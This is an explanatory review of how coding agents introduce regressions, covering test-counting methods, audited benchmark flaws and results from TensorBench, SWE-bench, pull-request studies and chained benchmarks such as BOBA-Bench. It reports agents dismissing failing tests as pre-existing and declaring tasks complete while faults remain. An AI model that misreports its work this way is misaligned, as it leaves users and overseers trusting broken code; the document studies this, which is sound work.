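# Why coding agents break working code and explain away failing tests, and how well tests and constraints guard against it

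## What is a regression, and how is one counted?

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a repository (the files of a software project together with their history), run commands and tests, and decide when a task is done. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. In software engineering, a regression is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. Human programmers and coding agents both cause regressions often. Agents also sometimes dismiss the failing tests as not their responsibility and keep building on the faulty code. How serious the problem appears depends a good deal on what one counts.

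### From request to submitted change

The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening files and running commands, and returns the output to the model. A task usually starts with a request in plain language, such as "let customers pay with gift cards". The agent searches the repository for the relevant code, edits a few files, runs a command, reads the error messages and edits again. When it stops, it reports that it has finished. The result is a patch, a list of lines to add and remove.

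In this loop, the agent may never learn whether its patch was right. In the experiments in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), the agent ends each request by calling a submit tool, without finding out whether it succeeded. The next request starts a new conversation with whatever code the previous one left behind, so the agent doesn't remember writing it.

Developers usually check for regressions with tests, which are small programs that run a piece of software and compare the result with the expected one. A unit test exercises one small part in isolation. For example, it might check that a shop's tax function returns 8 when given a price of 100 and a rate of 8%. An end-to-end test drives the whole running system as a user would, for example by opening the shop in a browser, filling a basket, paying and looking for the receipt. Unit tests are faster and their failures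 make the fault easier to locate, but end-to-end tests can catch faults in how parts interact, even when each part works alone.

A regression test is a test of any size that developers keep and rerun after later changes to check that old behaviour still holds. Many teams automate this with continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests every proposed change before anyone merges it into the shared code.

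### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass

Much of the research on agents' regressions takes its counting method from one benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started from about 90,000 pull requests (changes that developers propose for merging) in 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 in which a person had resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. For each one, they added the person's new tests to the code as it stood before the fix and ran them, then added the fix and ran the same tests again.

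A test that failed in the first run and passed in the second is called a fail-to-pass test, and it checks whether the patch does what was requested. Tests that passed both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they check behaviour that nobody asked to change. The agent gets the issue text and the old code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that both groups of tests are hidden from the agent and that its patch must pass all of them to count as a solution. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so most of the tests check old behaviour.

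Jimenez and colleagues drew the pass-to-pass group only from the test files that the human change had edited, so a patch that breaks something elsewhere in the project can still pass every test in the group. Some tasks may offer little of this protection, since *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes the pass-to-pass tests as present only "where available".

The alternative is to run every test. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) applies each patch to a fresh copy of a numerical computing library and runs its full test suite of 160 to 280 test functions, many with randomised inputs. It records a regression if any test that existed beforehand now fails. This method can catch more regressions, so the same patch could pass a SWE-bench-style evaluation and fail this one.

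### The four outcomes

Any single test, run once before a change and once after it, gives one of four results.

| Before | After | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | The behaviour this test exercises survived the change |
| pass | fail | A regression: this change broke something |
| fail | pass | The change added or repaired the behaviour |
| fail | fail | The fault is older than this change, or lies in the test or its environment |

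Only the pass-fail row counts against the agent's change. Identifying the tests in that row requires a baseline run, which is a run of the suite on the code before the change. Without it, a failing test could belong to either row that ends in "fail", and the remark "that test was already failing" is a guess.

A test can also go from pass to fail without a regression, for two reasons. The test may be flaky, meaning it can pass or fail on the same code, which repeated runs will usually reveal. Or the request may have required the change in behavior. If the shop's owner asks for tax to be rounded differently, a test of the old rounding should fail. SWE-bench handles this by ignoring any test that the human reference fix turned from pass to fail. Everyday work has no reference fix, so somebody has to decide whether the old test or the new code is wrong.

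A fail-fail result shows only that the latest change didn't break the test, though people tend to take it to mean that the agent is not at fault. Suppose that on Monday an agent adds gift cards, breaks the test for refunds and reports the work complete. On Tuesday a new session starts on the same code with a different request. The refund test now fails both before and after Tuesday's change. The agent can truthfully call this a "pre-existing failure", even though it caused the failure on Monday. To identify the cause, someone has to run the test on a version saved before Monday's session and find where it stopped passing.

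A test that already fails also can't reveal a new fault. If a second fault enters the refund code on Tuesday, the test fails just as it did before.

Inherited damage doesn't arise in SWE-bench, because every task starts from code that people wrote and the grading leaves out fail-fail tests. It can arise in Cuadron and Gupta's study, where agents work through 20 requests in a row on one repository. After each submission, Cuadron and Gupta rerun the hidden tests for all requests so far, which lets them identify which request caused a failure. When measuring the effect of building on a mistake, they count only failures of the new request's own tests and leave out inherited ones.

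### Ways of counting

Once the pass-fail tests are known, there are at least three ways to add them up, and they answer different questions.

The test-level regression rate is the number of pass-to-pass tests that broke divided by the number that ran, pooled across all changes. The instance-level regression rate is the share of changes that broke at least one such test. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) reports both. For long tasks that consist of many successive changes, the zero-regression rate is the share of tasks in which nothing ever broke. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for agents that maintain a codebase over many rounds.

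An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two agents each make 20 changes, five in each of four tasks. After each change, 500 pass-to-pass tests run, giving 10,000 test results per agent, and someone repairs any break before the next change begins. One of Agent A's changes breaks 300 tests. Agent B breaks one test in each task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
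| Test-level regression rate | 300 of 10,000 (3%) | 4 of 10,000 (0.04%) | B |
| Instance-level regression rate | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | A |
| Zero-regression rate (higher is better) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | A |

A is 75 times worse than B by the first measure but four times better by the second. The third measure depends on how the breaks are spread across tasks. If all four of B's breaks had been in the same task, B would have scored 75%, the same as A.

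Alonso and colleagues prefer the test-level rate because it reflects severity, arguing that a patch that breaks 322 tests differs in kind from a patch that breaks one. That seems right, but the number of failing tests is a poor measure of harm. One misspelled import, the line that loads one file into another, can stop 300 tests from running, but anyone who runs the suite will notice, and the repair may take a minute. A single failing refund test may mean that customers are losing money, and it is much easier to dismiss. Pooled counts also depend heavily on outliers. In the baseline runs of Alonso and colleagues, the patch for one task broke 322 of the 562 tests counted in the headline figure.

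The instance-level rate is probably more useful for deciding how closely to watch an agent, since it measures how often a change will need attention. The zero-regression rate is the strictest because the risk compounds over a task, so an agent that rarely breaks anything in a single change can still break something in most long tasks. If each change independently had a 5% chance of breaking something, a task of 20 changes would have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finishing with nothing broken.

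None of these rates means much without a completion rate beside it. An agent that submits an empty patch breaks nothing.

Terms also vary between papers, so a figure needs its definition. Cuadron and Gupta define the regression rate as the share of 20-request chains with at least one regression, which is the complement of a zero-regression rate. It will be far higher than an instance-level rate for the same agent. Jimenez and colleagues used the label "Regression" more narrowly than usual, for patches that break old tests and also pass none of the fail-to-pass tests. In one of their 2023 experiments, 436 of the 1,078 Claude 2 patches that could be applied received that label. Another 46 broke old tests but met some or all of the request and were labeled differently, so the count under the ordinary definition is 482.

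### What the tests leave out

All of these measures miss whatever the underlying tests miss. A test checks particular behaviour with particular inputs, and anything else can break without causing a failure. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) studied Qwen Code CLI, a harness for coding agents with more than 300 unit, integration and end-to-end tests, none of which measured how well the agent did its job. It found releases that passed the functional tests and CI checks but made the agent less effective or less efficient.

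*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) simulated a tool that prunes agents' patches, using tests to decide which edits are dispensable. When it used only pass-to-pass tests, the tool removed 2,540 necessary edits across 6,724 patches. That count overstates how many regressions these tests miss, because some of the edits implemented the requested fix, which pass-to-pass tests do not cover. Others implemented behaviour that the developers wanted but no existing test exercised. Because tests can miss such behaviour, a measured regression rate is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate, at least when flaky tests are under control.

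The tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, was meant to fix this problem in SWE-bench. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI kept 500 tasks that looked sound.

Eighteen months later the company withdrew its support for that set too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the request never mentioned. For example, one task from the code checker pylint is to show type hints in diagrams, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`.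 A correct solution that gives the function any other name fails before any test in the file runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond the request. One task from the algebra library sympy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI had picked them because a strong model kept failing them, so faulty tasks were bound to be common. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full set, but OpenAI did not audit the rest.

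OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgement, flagged 200 tasks, and a panel of engineers, five to a task, flagged 249. The audit again found overly strict tests and missing requirements. It also found tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers picked as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported such weak tests in the original SWE-bench. OpenAI retracted its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its task-by-task labels for either audit, so outsiders cannot use them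 to rescore older results without the bad tasks.

The faults these audits found are mostly in the tests of requested behaviour, so they distort completion rates and counts of silent misses (requests that an agent submits as complete although hidden tests of the requested behaviour fail) more than counts of regressions. Pass-to-pass tests, which are used to detect regressions, have at least passed on both the old code and the human fix. But the fail-to-pass group can also contain tests of old behaviour. SWE-bench runs the tests on the old code with the new test files already in place, so when such a file cannot load, as in the pylint task, every test in it fails and is classed as fail-to-pass. If an agent broke old behaviour covered by those tests, the break would not be counted as a regression.

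Newer benchmarks try to screen out bad tests before using them to grade agents. Cuadron and Gupta had models from three families compare every written request with its hidden tests, and rewrote the request until all three accepted it. They also required the original developers' patches to pass every hidden test at every step. Two models then attempted the requests blind and between them solved 78% of those in the final release. The researchers checked the unsolved requests for behaviour that the tests required but the request didn't mention, then rewrote those requests or kept them as hard but fair.

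## How often does a single change break working code?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, between about 2% and 45% of agent changes broke something. The lowest rates come from strong agents that repaired known bugs and could run the project's tests, and the highest from weaker agents that added features to a compiler and were told not to run its tests. Most studies of real pull requests report rates in between, but few of those researchers ran any tests, so "break" means something different in nearly every one of those studies.

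### New features in a compiler

The most direct measurement comes from Yan and Kjolstad, who published results for seven agents on TensorBench in June 2026. The library in this benchmark translates operations on tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions) into fast C++ code. Of the 199 tasks, 194 ask for a new feature and five ask the agent to reorganise existing code. Each agent tried each task once, with a two-hour limit. Many tasks require edits to code that many operations share, so one mistake can break operations unrelated to the request.

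A run passes only if it passes every old test and every test the agent wrote for the new feature. A failed run either broke an old test or failed only the agent's new tests. Yan and Kjolstad report the runs that passed and the runs that broke an old test. The last column below is the remainder, the runs that failed only the new tests.

| Agent | Passed | Broke an old test | Failed only its own tests |
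|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 | 129 (64.8%) | 32 (16.1%) | 38 (19.1%) |
| Codex 5.5 | 117 (58.8%) | 47 (23.6%) | 35 (17.6%) |
| Claude 4.6 | 85 (42.7%) | 54 (27.1%) | 60 (30.2%) |
| Codex 5.4 | 77 (38.7%) | 73 (36.7%) | 49 (24.6%) |
| Codex 5.3 | 72 (36.2%) | 56 (28.1%) | 71 (35.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 | 63 (31.7%) | 89 (44.7%) | 47 (23.6%) |
| Qwen3 | 44 (22.1%) | 90 (45.2%) | 65 (32.7%) |

The newer Claude version passes more tasks than the older one and breaks fewer old tests. Codex 5.4 passed five more tasks than Codex 5.3 but broke old tests in 17 more tasks. Its pass rate still rose slightly because the rate counts both kinds of failure together, and failures confined to the agent's own tests fell by 22. The pass rate alone doesn't show that the newer Codex broke old tests more often.

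Each task was run once, so chance could account for some of these differences. Assuming the runs are independent, the rise from 56 to 73 is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold, while the drop from 54 to 32 between the Claude versions is significant.

Individual runs show how separate the two skills are. Claude 4.7 had to add dropout, an operation that randomly zeroes some of the stored values. All 187 old tests still passed, as did 52 of the 53 tests it wrote. The run counts as a failure because the remaining test failed, after the new code silently converted high-precision numbers to a lower precision. Codex 5.5 had 19 runs with the opposite result, more than any other agent. In those runs, all its own tests passed but at least one old test failed, so it would have missed the problem if it had run only its own tests.

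Patch size alone doesn't explain how much code the models broke. Codex 5.4 wrote larger patches than 5.3, with a median of 591 changed lines against 485 in successful runs, but Claude 4.7 wrote the largest, with a median of 808, and broke the least.

These rates probably overstate what the same agents would break in ordinary use. Every task description ended with an instruction not to run the test suite, so an agent that obeyed had no chance to notice a failing test and fix the problem. Some agents ran tests anyway, including Claude 4.7 in 33 of its 129 successful runs. Without a human reference solution to identify old tests that the request made obsolete, the rates may also count failures of those tests as breaks, although this should be uncommon because most tasks add something new. The rates come from a single codebase with an unusually thorough test suite, and equally bad patches would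 cause fewer recorded breaks in a project with less thorough tests.

### Bugs that need edits in several places

An earlier experiment gave agents the tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) collected 404 "multi-hunk" bugs, 372 from Java projects and 32 from Python projects, whose original fixes each changed at least two separate regions of code. The Java runs took place between September and November 2025 and the Python runs in April and May 2026. Both used the same models, so the results describe the agents of late 2025. Claude Code used Sonnet 4.5, Codex used GPT-5, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen Code used Qwen3-coder-flash. The prompt included the commands for running the tests and an instruction to ensure there were no regressions.

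For each repair, the researchers subtracted the number of failing tests afterwards from the number before. A positive result means fewer failures.

| Agent | Left no test failing | Average reduction in failures | Repairs that added failures | Worst repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 92.8% | 2.17 | 1.7% | 80 more failures |
| Codex | 87.4% | 2.16 | 2.5% | 47 more |
| Gemini CLI | 43.1% | −2.10 | 11.3% | 488 more |
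| Qwen Code | 27.0% | −1.50 | 10.4% | 543 more |

About one in ten repairs by the two weaker agents increased the number of failures, and a few increased it dramatically. Nashid and colleagues report that these agents introduced one or two new failures per repair on average, but a typical repair did not. Qwen Code's average was 1.5, and about 1.4 of that came from a single repair, out of nearly 400, that added 543 failures. Most of its repairs (58.1%) left the number of failures unchanged.

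The subtraction also hides some breaks, because a patch that repairs three tests and breaks two others counts as an improvement. So 1.7% is the minimum share of Claude Code's repairs that broke existing tests. The maximum is 7.2%, because all its other repairs left no test failing and so can't have broken one. The same reasoning puts Codex between 2.5% and 12.6%. The regression figures also leave out patches that did not compile, including 25 from Gemini CLI, so they understate how often it broke code.

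Even the 7.2% is less than half the rate for the newer Claude 4.7 on TensorBench. The model had improved in the meantime, so the difference must come from the conditions. A bug with a failing test gives the agent a clear target, and access to the suite lets it catch its own mistakes before it stops.

Comparable figures for the newest models are scarce. *SWE-sweep* (2026), in which agents look for bugs and fix them, reports a regression in 6 of 100 runs by Opus 5, 17 by Sol 5.6 and 5 by Terra 5.6. But these regressions appear to be fixes that an agent made and then broke later in the same run, so the figures can't be compared with those above.

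### Breaking changes in pull requests

Benchmarks don't measure what happens in projects where people choose the tasks and review the results. Most of the evidence on this comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code opened on GitHub. Most studies use a version that ends in July 2025.

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare breaking changes by agents and humans in Python projects. A breaking change alters part of a program that other code may depend on, for example by renaming a function or changing its parameters. The researchers looked for these changes without running any code. For every source file changed in each commit, they reconstructed the affected fragments as they stood before and after. They then parsed both versions into syntax trees, which represent the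 structure of the code, and a detector compared the trees against 17 patterns of removal, modification and addition.

It flagged 3.45% of the agents' file changes and 7.40% of the humans'. The picture is different within types of work:

| Type of work | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
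| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and chores are routine upkeep. Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than humans at building and riskier at maintenance. The maintenance finding seems worth taking seriously, because a refactoring is supposed not to change behaviour. The division is less clean than the paper's title suggests, since the researchers grouped performance work with building, and the agents' rate for performance work is more than four times the humans'. They give no sample sizes or significance tests for the individual types of change.

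The low human rates for maintenance don't show who is more careful, either. A developer adding a feature may change an interface on purpose, knowing who uses it, and the detector would flag that change just as it would an accidental one.

The paper also reports a "confidence trap". Nearly all the agents' pull requests had a confidence score of 8, 9 or 10, and the rates of flagged changes were 3.94%, 3.96% and 3.16% respectively. Even if these scores reflect the agents' own confidence, they predicted very little, since the rate was only slightly lower at the top score and there were almost no low scores for comparison. It is unclear whose confidence they reflect, because the paper doesn't explain how the agents came to give a score, and pull requests don't normally include one. The scores may come from whatever model labelled the type of work in the dataset, which would make them unrelated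 to the agents' views of their own code.

Static detection of this kind works on tens of thousands of changes without building the projects, and it can find a removed function that no test calls. Two of the researchers checked 94 flagged changes by hand and confirmed about 95% of them. This measures how often a flag is right, but not how many breaks the detector misses.

The detector probably misses most of what the previous section called regressions. If an agent's edit makes a shop's tax function return 80 where it used to return 8, the function keeps its name and parameters, so the edit matches no structural pattern. The detector also can't establish that anything failed, since a renamed function may have had no users, or the agent may have updated every caller in the same pull request. Because the analysis goes commit by commit, a function that one commit removes and the next restores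 would still count. The rates are best read as a measure of how often agents alter interfaces, which is one of several ways to break working code.

### What happens after the merge

Another approach is to check whether anyone later has to undo or repair the change. Three studies from 2026 did this using AIDev data, and their results conflict on whether agents do better or worse than humans.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change. The revert rate was 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for Codex, 10.5% for Claude Code, 11.4% for Cursor, 12.5% for Copilot and 14.5% for Devin. Only the rates for Codex and Devin differed from the human rate by more than chance would explain.

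The method makes comparisons with humans risky for two reasons. First, it searched only the file that each pull request changed most, and flagged commits whose message looked like a revert. As described, this could count a revert of someone else's change to the same file, and it misses cases where a developer rewrites the faulty code without calling it a revert. Second, the human pull requests came from 810 repositories where agents were active, whereas the Codex figure covers 17,756 merged pull requests, far more than those repositories contain. Some of Codex's advantage may therefore be due to the projects that used it.

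Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, controlled for the project and got a different answer. For each merged pull request, they looked for one merged in the next 30 days that was labelled as a fix and edited one of the same files. They then used a language model, checked against human judgements, to decide whether the later change repaired something the first had introduced. Over the same period, 3.68% of agent merges needed such a fix, against 2.34% of human merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

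In this study, Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes of the five agents, at 5.5%, though it had the lowest rate of reverts in Kraishan's study. Both results could be right, because developers may revert changes that aren't worth saving and patch ones that nearly work. Codex itself made 59% of the fixes to its merged changes. A follow-up fix may also be weaker evidence of a regression than a revert, since a new feature that never worked properly needs fixing too.

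The third study, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), traced bugs back to the commits that introduced them. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by humans, all from Python projects, using data up to November 2025. Agents were about as likely as humans to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences were not significant.

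None of this evidence supports a large gap in either direction for merged code. The comparison within repositories has the best controls, so the evidence leans, if at all, towards agents' code needing somewhat more repair. But merged code has already passed review, and the share of changes that pass varies widely. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), developers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and only 43% of Copilot's. We can learn little from revert rates about the changes that reviewers rejected.

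Those rejections are also a poor measure of breakage. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 of them and found signs of technical failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for process reasons, such as duplicating other work, and the rest had no visible reason. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), a similar analysis of rejected bug fixes, attributes 21 closures to failed CI runs or tests and only one to a breaking change.

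CI results are more direct evidence about tests. Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, analysed 61,837 automated runs triggered by agents' pull requests. The success rate was 93% for Copilot, 77% for Devin and 72% for Cursor. (Codex and Claude had only 180 and 37 runs.) A run can fail because of a formatting rule or a faulty configuration, and without a baseline run nobody knows whether the same check was already failing, so the other 7% to 28% of runs can't simply be counted as regressions. The study also doesn't compare agents with humans. Copilot had the highest success rate of the three but the lowest merge rate of all five agents, which suggests that reviewers reject a good deal of code for faults that the checks don't cover.

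### Why the rates are so far apart

The most obvious reason is that TensorBench runs a whole test suite and SWE-bench runs only part of one. Lighter checks miss more faults. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis which found that 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench were wrong but got through because of a flaw in its validation.

The changes also differ in size by about a factor of ten. The median Codex pull request in Kraishan's sample changed 63 lines, while successful Codex patches on TensorBench had medians of roughly 500 to 700 lines. Bigger changes have more chances to go wrong. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix.

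The rate also depends on the unit counted. Using the same data and detector, Ferdous and colleagues flagged 3.45% of agents' file changes but 11.3% of their pull requests. For humans the figures were 7.40% and 21.18%. Comparing humans with agents by pull request is less fair than comparing them by file change, because the human pull requests contained about 36 file changes each and the agents' about five. Definitions can matter even more. Of the agent merges that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed for a full 30 days, 22.9% had a later fix that touched the same file, but only 4.5% had one that passed verification. Without the verification step, the reported rate would have been about five times as high. Alonso and colleagues' headline rate counts individual tests, so it isn't comparable with any of these.

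The studies also sample agents unevenly. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that counting pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show Claude Code use, because people mostly run it on their own machines and commit the result directly. Kraishan's revert rate for Claude Code is based on 267 merges, and the fix rate in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues on 63. The pull-request studies appeared in 2026 but mostly describe agents from the first half of 2025, so their evidence is older than the TensorBench results, even though some of them were published later.

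## What happens over many changes in a row?

When an agent makes many changes to the same code, small failure rates add up. In the largest experiment so far, agents worked through 20 requests in a row. On average, they left everything working at the end in 51% of attempts and had no failures along the way in about 40%, which is close to what simple compounding predicts. Benchmarks with larger requests report much lower success rates, though some of those figures come from models well out of date.

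### How the benchmarks chain requests

Most benchmarks reset the code after every task. In a chained benchmark, the agent starts each new request from the code it left after the previous one, including any faults. The largest is BOBA-Bench, which Cuadron and Gupta, two researchers at Amazon, published in November 2026. SWE-CI, from Chen and colleagues, appeared in March. In each SWE-CI task, the agent starts from one version of a project and works toward another that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later.

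*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows one feature of a real project as its developers extended it. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives agents chains of longer jobs, such as upgrading a whole interpreter. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups the commits between two releases of a project into milestones and has agents work through them.

| Benchmark | Chains | Requests per chain | Size of a request |
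|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench | 280 | 20 | 73 changed lines (median) |
| SWE-CI | 100 | up to 20 rounds | up to five requirements |
| FeatureArc | 73 | 2 to 10 | 426 changed lines (median) |
| Multi-step SWE | 69 | 5 to 15 | two to four hours allowed |
| SWE-Milestone | 7 | 14 on average | 570 changed lines (mean) |

The benchmarks also differ in what the agent knows. BOBA-Bench opens a new conversation for each request, so the agent can learn about its earlier work only from the code and its history. FeatureArc uses one conversation for all requests. Neither shows the agent any hidden test results.

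SWE-CI splits the work between two agents. An "architect" looks at which tests still fail and writes requirements, and a "programmer" writes code to meet them. A test that the programmer breaks in one round can therefore turn up in the next round's requirements, which gives the programmer indirect feedback. Multi-step SWE hides the tests it grades with, but many of its steps include practice checks that the agent can run.

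All five let the agent continue from the faulty code after a failure. Cuadron and Gupta point to others, such as StaminaBench, that stop at the first failure. Those can show how long an agent lasts before failing, but not how a mistake affects its later work.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built their chains from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They looked for runs of consecutive commits that changed both the code and its tests, and kept the runs with at least one test that failed before the changes and passed after them. A language model wrote each request from the new tests, without seeing the developers' code. Each chain consists of twenty of these requests in their original order.

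The agents aren't told that more requests are coming. Ten models made eight attempts at each of the 280 chains, or 22,400 attempts in all.

A chain counts as completed if the repository passes every hidden test after the last request, even if tests failed earlier. The strict measure also requires that the code passed each request's tests at the time and that no passing test ever broke. The regression column counts every attempt with at least one regression, whether or not the agent later repaired it.

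| Model | Completed | Strict | Had a regression | Completed at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 72.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 77.5% |
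| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 60.0% |
| Mean | 51.4% | 39.6% | 35.2% | 70.5% |

(The paper's text gives the strict average as 39%.) The two newest Opus models are clearly ahead and Opus 4.8 is clearly behind. The seven in between are mostly too close to rank.

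In 44% of first attempts that went wrong, the first failure included a regression, usually in something the same agent had built a few requests earlier. The rest were silent misses, in which only the newly requested behaviour failed.

### Success on single requests

The paper's abstract contrasts the 51% for chains with a 95% success rate on requests taken one at a time. It doesn't show how the 95% was calculated, but the figure is close to the 93% to 97% success rates in an experiment where agents attempted single requests on the developers' own code. In chains, the same agents completed only 66% (Opus 4.8) to 84% (Opus 5.5) of requests.

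Most of the drop comes from the grading rule rather than from agents failing several times as often once they are in a chain. A request in a chain counts as complete only if tests that earlier requests left failing now pass as well, so one early mistake can count against every later request until it is fixed. Opus 5.5 introduced a new failure at 4.2% of its requests and only left an old one in place at another 12.9%. Across all ten models, the figures are 8.6% and 18.3%.

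Agents introduced new failures more often when the repository already had one, in 15.8% of requests compared with 6.6% when all earlier tests passed. Some of that gap may exist because chains that fail early contain harder requests.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose an agent that has not failed so far has a chance *h* of failing at the next request. If *h* is the same at every request, the share of chains with no failure after *n* requests is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

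For Opus 5.5, the failure rate per request, *h*, is about 2.8%. The expected share of clean 20-request chains is therefore 0.972^20, or about 57%, and 55.7% of its first attempts were clean. For Opus 4.8, *h* is about 6%, roughly twice as high, which lowers the expected share by about half, to 29%. The observed share was 27.5%.

| Requests so far | Opus 5.5, predicted | Opus 5.5, observed | Opus 4.8, predicted | Opus 4.8, observed |
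|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.8% | 90.7% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 75.4% | 53.9% | 52.5% |
| 15 | 65.3% | 66.4% | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| 20 | 56.7% | 55.7% | 29.0% | 27.5% |

The match at 20 requests isn't much of a test, because Cuadron and Gupta estimated *h* from the same chains. The earlier rows are better evidence. If agents did well at first and much worse later, the observed shares would start far above the predictions and drop steeply towards the end, but they stay within four points of the predictions throughout. The risk does rise for some models, however. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 3.3% per request over the first five requests to 6.7% over the last five, and no model had a lower rate at the end than at the start.

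Cuadron and Gupta argue that agents do badly on chains because they build on mistakes they haven't noticed. That can't explain the strict figure, because a chain fails the strict measure at the first mistake the tests detect, before the agent can build on that mistake. Ordinary mistakes, compounded over a chain, are enough to explain it. At the 5% failure rate in the earlier example, an agent would finish only 36% of chains cleanly even if its earlier work never affected its later work, and the ten models averaged 39.6%.

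To finish 90% of 20-request chains without a failure, an agent would need a first-failure rate of no more than about one in 190 requests. Opus 5.5's rate is about one in 36.

Some requests are riskier than others, even though the average risk stays steady. On the first attempt, all ten models failed somewhere in 44 of the 280 chains, and none failed in 46 others. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have fallen into each group. When two models both failed in the same chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The formula describes a large mix of work fairly well, but a project full of difficult requests will go wrong much sooner than it predicts.

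### After the first failure

Unnoticed mistakes matter more for the rest of the chain. A chain that fails the strict measure can still end with everything working if the agent repairs what it broke. On first attempts, 1,697 of 2,800 chains broke at some point, and 360 of those (21%) had recovered by the last request. These recoveries explain the gap between the completion rate and the strict rate.

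Only 27% of the 12,401 tests that failed along the way ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. If an agent didn't repair a fault soon, it probably never did. Nobody told the agents that anything was wrong, so these figures describe what agents repair without being prompted.

Agents may do better when they remember their earlier work. In a separate set of runs on the same chains, Cuadron and Gupta kept one conversation throughout each chain. Claude Fable 5 passed every request in 65.7% of chains, compared with a strict score of 36.4% on its first attempts with a new conversation each time. GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11 to 16 points higher than in the main experiment. The two sets of runs used slightly different protocols, so I would not attribute the whole difference to memory, but it is large enough to matter for anyone deciding when to start a new session.

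On a subset of 58 chains, four models completed no more under the more elaborate harnesses Codex CLI, OpenHands or pi than under the minimal harness of the main experiment. GLM-5.3-Flash completed far fewer, dropping by 29 points under Codex CLI.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Some of the failures were probably caused by faulty tests. A model judge that could rerun the code attributed 795 of the 4,787 first-attempt failures (17%) to a hidden test that was stricter than the request or contradicted it. No person checked these labels. If faulty tests caused the same share of Opus 5.5's first failures, its true *h* would be about 2.3%, and about 62% of its chains would be clean instead of 57%. More than a third would still not be clean.

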